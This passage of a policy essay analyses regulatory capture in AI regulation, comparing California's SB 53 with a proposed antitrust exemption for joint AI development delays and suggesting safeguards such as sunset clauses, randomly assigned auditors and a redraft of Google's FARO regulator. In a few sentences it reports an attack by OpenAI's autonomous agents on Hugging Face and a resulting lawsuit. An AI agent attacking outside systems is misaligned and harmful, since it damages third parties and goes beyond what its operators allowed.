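Accusations that the companies have captured the rules would be an informative eighth sign only if captured rules drew them more often than sound ones did.

A warning sign is evidence of capture only if it appears more often in captured rules than in sound ones. As an invented example, suppose companies have captured 20 of every 100 proposed rules, and a sign appears in 80 percent of the captured rules and 40 percent of the sound ones. It then appears in 16 captured rules and 32 sound ones, so a rule that shows it has a one in three chance of being captured, up from one in five. If critics instead allege capture against 90 percent of both kinds, they accuse 18 captured rules and 72 sound ones, and an accused rule still has a one in five chance of being captured. No one has counted how often any of the seven signs appears in sound rules, so no one can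 yet use them to calculate the probability that a real law was captured.

Accusations of self-interest seem to come almost automatically in AI. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's suspicions, which Godoy reported, rest on the same reasoning. Both arguments only point out who would benefit, which is not enough to pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

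Some accusations of regulatory capture are objections to regulation in general. David Sacks complained in August that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both could be right about regulation, but neither argument shows whether Anthropic has captured its regulators.

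Companies cannot use accusations as evidence of their own virtue, either. Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype", doomerism or regulatory capture, but sincere and insincere companies would both attract those accusations.

An accusation is useful when it leads to evidence that others can check. The claim that companies weakened SB 53 is convincing because a legislative committee's analysis supports it, and it would be just as convincing if an opponent of the companies had found that analysis.

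### How SB 53 and the antitrust exemption compare

The signs give different results for SB 53, which imposes duties, and the antitrust exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill, which gives permission.

| Warning sign | SB 53 | Antitrust exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beneficiary is absent or objects | Unclear: legislators debated it publicly, but officials withheld records of the late changes | Unclear: safety groups support the bill, while some customers are suing over a slowdown |
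| Incumbents write the text | Present: Anthropic negotiated over the wording, and a committee made cuts to satisfy opponents | Unclear: a law institute advised the sponsors, and the companies' role is uncertain |
| Competitors control entry | Absent: developers need no licence, and smaller ones escape the main duties | Present: read literally, it could let cloud companies jointly refuse a rival's model |
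| Existing firms benefit without changing conduct | Unclear: it requires little that is new, but also gives them little | Unclear: companies must delay something, but may not use the time for safety |
| Each jurisdiction's rule helps extend the next | Present: New York copied it, and Anthropic's federal draft resembles it | Absent: supporters have no similar exemption elsewhere to match |
| Justification changes but the request does not | Absent: the aim stayed the same and the request shrank | Unclear: the emphasis moved from theft to slowing down, but events also changed |
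| No evidence that the rule achieves its aim | Unclear: disclosure may help lawmakers learn, but the law missed an early test | Present: nobody has shown that a joint delay makes AI safer |

The two warning signs clearly present in SB 53 both involve weakening the rules. Companies helped weaken the bill's text, and New York then adopted most of that text in place of a stronger bill, though with some stricter additions. SB 53's history is the reverse of the booksellers' campaigns, because Senator Wiener had the same goal in 2024 and 2025, preventing catastrophic harm, but asked for less after the governor's veto.

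It is harder to judge whether SB 53 works. Disclosure may well help lawmakers write better rules, and no one could have had much evidence that it would before the law took effect. But the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, which is the kind of event it should help California understand. If legislators fix that gap, that would count in the law's favor.

The exemption's effect on market entry is less simple than the table shows. Companies that agreed to wait could not make anyone else wait, so a startup might use the time to catch up. The danger is that the exemption's broad wording might let companies limit other developers' models, which the sponsors may not have intended.

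The exemption might also help existing firms without making anyone safer. Amodei says coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives companies a good reason to join, but it also means those already ahead would probably stay ahead. He insists that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". But the exemption in the bill depends on the companies' purpose, which is harder for a court to judge than how many people they assigned to safety work during the delay.

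People outside the talks know little about who wants what wording. Law360 reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but that doesn't mean they drafted one. The change in emphasis is also ambiguous. The July bill already allowed delays, although much of the discussion around it concerned theft by Chinese competitors. In September Amodei put slowing down first, and explained that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. Because his new reason followed a new event, it is less suspicious than if it had followed a lost vote.

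This exemption is not a response to one in another jurisdiction. One of the Chamber's experts worried about a different kind of ratchet, in which courts and agencies that accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition would have to consider many other social goals too. Industries of all kinds could then ask for the same treatment.

The case for a joint delay still rests on argument rather than evidence. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody knows whether the companies would use the time well, or whether developers outside the agreement would cancel the benefit by pressing ahead. It is also unclear whether antitrust law is holding the companies back. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But the three may have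 avoided the subjects most likely to get them sued. If so, the lack of evidence has an innocent explanation, which is that they could not safely try a joint delay without the exemption.

Each proposal clearly shows two signs, but those in the exemption deserve more weight because it would give companies a valuable permission, as copyright did, and the bill sets no date for them to reapply. Counting the signs would not show which proposal is worse, partly because some tend to occur together. A company that writes the text, for example, can also leave other people out of the discussion.

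## Which safeguards carry over, and what would they cost?

Lawmakers can often guard a rule against capture by adding clauses to it. Moss and Carpenter call for more attention to prevention in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. But a clause that weakens a bad rule can also weaken a good one, so each safeguard reduces safety somewhat.

### Sunset clauses suit permissions better than duties

When the Licensing Act expired in 1695, the Stationers' Company needed a new vote to keep its monopoly and did not get one. Other industries have won renewals. In 1957 Congress limited what the operators of American nuclear plants would have to pay after an accident. Congress intended the limit to last ten years, while the industry was young, but has renewed it repeatedly, including in 2024 for another 40 years.

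Safety rules can lapse even when they are popular. One federal program required chemical plants to guard dangerous materials against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, and the industry's main trade group also supported renewal. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program expired within days. Companies that dislike a safety duty may only need to wait for a similar lapse. Suppose a testing law needs renewal every five years, and each time Congress has a one in five chance of missing the deadline for unrelated reasons. The chance that the law survives four renewals is 0.8^4, or 41 percent.

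Copyright law has also put expiry dates on the wrong provisions. The ban on breaking digital locks, passed in 1998, is permanent, but exemptions from it expire every three years. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones to change networks, and Congress didn't restore it until 2014.

In AI, a sunset clause would suit the antitrust exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill, which has none. Congress put one in a similar law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about attacks. That law expired during the government shutdown of October 2025, and companies went without its protection for about six weeks. A grace period of a few months would have prevented the gap. A sunset clause also suits the House draft's override of state AI laws, which would already expire after three years.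 A duty to test models should instead have a review date and stay in force until lawmakers replace it.

### A way round a gatekeeper

In 1710 Parliament gave book owners an alternative if the Stationers' Company refused to register their books, though Deazley notes that a drafting error spoiled it. More recently, practicing dentists in North Carolina had a similar power over their competitors because they held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without a dentist's licence to stop whitening teeth, although the law did not clearly forbid it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board run by competitors is exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

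An AI law could let a developer apply directly to a government agency if an industry body refused to approve its model or took too long to answer. Rivals would have no part in the agency's decision. The agency should apply the same safety standard as the industry body, or developers would choose the more lenient one. It would also need its own technical staff, because if it relied on the industry body's advice, developers would not have an independent route to approval.

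### Rights for the people a rule is supposed to help

American law once gave authors a second 28-year copyright term, partly so that they could sell a successful work again on better terms. In 1917 the lyricist George Graff sold his rights in a group of songs, including "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling", for $1,600. The sale included the second term, which had not yet begun, and in 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that it was binding. After that, a publisher could require the second term as part of the original contract. In 1976 Congress therefore did not let authors sign away in advance their right to reclaim a work. Record companies still tried to avoid this rule in 1999 by classifying recordings as works made for hire.

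AI employees have faced similar contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The company then dropped the terms. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of lawbreaking and so may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal practice. Pielemeier and colleagues found that both Anthropic and OpenAI support mandatory whistleblower protection across the industry. This protection should also cover contractors, and no employment agreement should be able to remove it. The main drawback is that some reports will be mistaken or reveal security flaws, which is a reason to send them to a government office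 with secure systems.

AI safety laws could also give injured people a right to compensation. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek fines, and the money does not go to victims, who have to rely on other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under California's computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted autonomously.

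Compensation is a weak safeguard against the largest disasters. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion in damage, a court could make it pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Aviation law reduces this problem by keeping official accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can use other evidence. An AI incident law could do the same.

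### Independent evidence before a vote

In December 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked Andrew Gowers, a former editor of the *Financial Times*, to review the country's intellectual property laws. British record companies wanted Europe to lengthen copyright in sound recordings from 50 years to 95. Gowers commissioned a study from researchers at Cambridge and concluded that the extension would cost consumers money without encouraging enough new music to justify it. His review, published a year later, advised keeping the term at 50 years. It also proposed a rule that governments should not change the length or scope of protection for existing works.

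The record industry responded with an advertisement in the *Financial Times* signed by thousands of musicians. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who had represented Eldred, noticed that some of the signatories were dead, including the singer Lonnie Donegan.

The British government followed Gowers's advice at first, and in 2007 it rejected a parliamentary committee's call for a longer term. But in December 2008 the culture secretary, Andy Burnham, said there was a "moral case" for performers to benefit from their work throughout their lives. Britain later supported the 70-year term that Europe adopted in 2011. The European Commission had ignored its own University of Amsterdam study, which also advised against an extension. In May 2011 a second British review, by Ian Hargreaves, concluded that celebrities and important companies had distorted copyright policy.

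Gowers could only advise, so ministers did not have to show that he was wrong, and Burnham made a moral argument that did not address Gowers's figures. An AI law could require an independent office to publish its estimate of a bill's effects on safety and competition before a vote, and require the bill's sponsor to answer in writing. Legislators could still ignore the office, but they would have to do so publicly. California came close to this with SB 53's expert group, although nobody had to explain why the legislature later removed the audits.

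Delay would do more harm in AI than it did in copyright, because a new AI model may become dangerous within months, while Europe's deliberation over royalties on 1950s recordings put nobody in danger. The office should therefore have a fixed deadline for its estimate, perhaps 60 days, after which legislators could vote without it.

### Paying someone to speak for the public

In 1988, California voters passed a measure that lets anyone challenge an insurer's proposed rates and recover the cost if the challenge makes a substantial contribution. This addresses Olson's problem, since no single driver would pay an actuary to save a few dollars. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz uses insurance as the test case for such programs in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Most of the money has gone to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure. Insurers complain that its challenges delay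 rate changes. Consumer Watchdog's success shows that public funding can create a capable opponent for an industry, but also that one group may end up representing everyone.

An equivalent for AI would pay independent researchers and public interest groups to examine proposed standards and give them access to the evidence. It would have to start early. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the most important stage might come before anyone writes a draft, because the choice of problem largely determines what the draft looks like. The interviewees also favored formal opportunities for public comment, but those help most when people can afford to prepare comments. To limit delay, the law could fund several groups in advance and give them the same deadline as the companies.

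### Money and staff that companies do not control

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to hire reviewers, and patients have received new drugs sooner as a result. But the program must be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the researchers were right, the deadlines mattered more than the source of the money, so a law that requires AI companies to pay fees should not also let them negotiate how quickly the regulator works.

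New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers pay for the state's new AI office. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of standard-writing. They also want to tie funding to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its models after an unwelcome result. An independent regulator that relies on public money may get too little from the legislature to hire engineers, and without them it will not find many problems.

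Controls on hiring between regulators and the firms they oversee also matter. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors. Some of the board's employees later took jobs at KPMG, one of the firms it inspected, and helped KPMG learn which audits the board was about to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

A mandatory waiting period between working for the regulator and working for a frontier developer would make this harder, but it could also discourage good engineers from joining the regulator. One of Wei's interviewees said that government ethics offices often do not know the AI industry well enough to spot a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service and stable careers in evaluation, so that working for a regulator is more than preparation for a job at an AI company.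 These measures would take years to produce experienced staff.

### Choosing auditors at random

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories polluted less.

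The experiment shows that auditors may hide violations from a regulator when they depend on the company for their next contract. Because it changed several things at once, it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

Anthropic supports assigning auditors at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, but the White House accord lets each company choose its own. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that the companies were "going to be policing each other". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

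Random assignment would work badly if only two or three firms were qualified to audit a frontier model. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works, and every change of auditor gives more people access to valuable secrets. Keeping the same auditor for three years before randomly choosing another would reduce both of these problems.

### Duties that match the risk

Exempting small companies protects competition, but the exemption may grow. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress placed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise that threshold. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, although regulators could still apply some rules to smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach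 had weakened its supervision.

The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could rise in the same way. A safer way to protect newcomers is to pay for their tests instead of exempting them. Suppose a test costs $10 million and five new developers need one each year. Four established companies with revenue of $10 billion each could cover the $50 million with 0.125 percent of their revenue. The shared testing equipment that Nguyen and colleagues propose would also reduce the cost for newcomers. Developers of weaker models could then have lighter duties because their models are less dangerous, regardless of company size.

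### An official in the room

When competitors coordinate, someone without a stake in the market should be able to see what they agree to. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets companies cooperate in an emergency with some protection from antitrust law. A government official leads the meetings where they prepare an agreement, the antitrust authorities can attend, and there is a full transcript. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Officials used this law in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

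The Schiff–Banks bill requires much less, since companies would only have to notify the Justice Department of an agreed delay. Requiring an official to attend the companies' discussions and a transcript to be kept would help a court check later whether safety was the real purpose. Companies might speak less freely, and spies would want the transcript, so the government should store it securely and publish a summary. If an attack is under way, the companies should still be able to act first and notify officials within a day.

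Supervision can fail if officials want the same thing as the companies. From 1933 until the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935, the Roosevelt administration let industries write codes of "fair competition" under government supervision. Many of the codes limited production or kept prices up, which was partly what the government wanted during the Depression. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who distrusts AI antitrust exemptions, is now a vice chair of the White House task force and attended the meeting that set the audit deadlines. His presence should make a hidden cartel less likely, but a written record would remain after he left.

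### Who proposed which words?

Since 1993, American agencies have had to tell the public which changes to a major regulation the White House suggested during its review. Congress has no similar rule for bills, so it took a hearing to find out where the wording of the 1999 amendment on sound recordings came from. A legislature could require sponsors of AI bills to publish any outside draft they receive and name whoever proposed each important change. This would make public Anthropic's confidential draft for Congress and the requests that led to the cuts in SB 53.

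Disclosure would barely reduce safety, as long as sponsors could remove details that would help an attacker. But people could easily evade it by talking on the phone instead of writing, and most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency rules were enough to limit industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another was more hopeful, citing American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as examples of strict enforcement. Disclosure is most useful when an opponent has the time and money to read the documents before the vote.

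### Redrafting the industry-funded regulator

Google's proposal for the FARO, an industry-funded regulator of frontier AI, already includes government supervision and some independent directors. The table shows how the proposal's other provisions could change. The numbers in the table are only starting points.

| Subject | Google's proposal | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Independent and industry directors, in unspecified proportions | The National Academies of Sciences nominate nine outside directors, and the supervising agency chooses from the list. Members elect four others. |
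| Money | Industry pays | Congress funds the writing of standards for five years at a time. Members pay fixed fees for testing and audits. |
| Staff | Market salaries | The same, with a two-year wait before anyone who oversaw a developer can work for it |
| Auditors | Developers hire their own | The regulator draws an auditor by lot, pays a fixed fee and has others repeat some of the work. |
| Audit reports | The developer can respond and plan corrections first, and the final report is confidential | The supervising agency receives the original findings. A public version follows within 90 days, without details that would help an attacker. |
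| Who must join | Developers above 10^26 calculations, until a federal agency or the FARO writes a test of what models can do | The federal agency writes the test. The computation threshold applies until the test is ready. |
| Newcomers | No separate route | After a refusal, or 45 days without a decision, a developer can go directly to the supervising agency. |
| Joint delays | No specific rule | An official attends and keeps a record. A delay ends after six months unless the agency renews it, and the permission to coordinate expires after three years. |
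| Other rights | No specific rule | Employees and contractors can report dangers to the agency. Passing an audit does not prevent injured people from suing. |

The clause on directors avoids the industry veto in Thomas's design. Letting developers correct problems before a report is final encourages quick repairs, so the redraft keeps this provision but also requires that the agency receive the original findings. Otherwise, a company that repaired the same kind of fault every year would always appear to have a clean record.

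Google's plan would also have a developer attest before each major release that it had followed its own safety framework. The redraft would add fines for false statements and set them in proportion to revenue, whereas SB 53 has a fixed maximum. Testing duties would not expire, but an independent office would review them every three years and publish its findings before anyone changed the duties.

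The redraft would be slower and more expensive than Google's version. Releasing a model might take several weeks longer, and a lottery would sometimes assign an auditor who knew less about the developer than the previous auditor did. For an urgent security repair, the regulator should be able to approve a release first and finish the audit afterward.

Political control is the largest remaining risk. The redraft moves power from companies to a federal agency that the White House could control, which was Gadinis's objection. A list of nominees limits whom the agency can appoint but cannot make it enforce anything. Congress would also have to pass the law, and Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal AI legislation after the September accord.

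The redraft also keeps Google's view of which problems need a special regulator. Google wants the FARO to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and existing law to cover most everyday uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google help decide what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and protect funding for research on matters such as privacy. That would lead the regulator to consider more kinds of harm, though it might distract a small staff from the most dangerous models.

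Even an independent regulator might use tests that miss the danger. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and that early results deserve only provisional confidence. Google hopes other governments will automatically accept models the FARO has approved. If they do, a mistake in the FARO's tests could spread to other countries, so those governments should keep the right to run their own tests.
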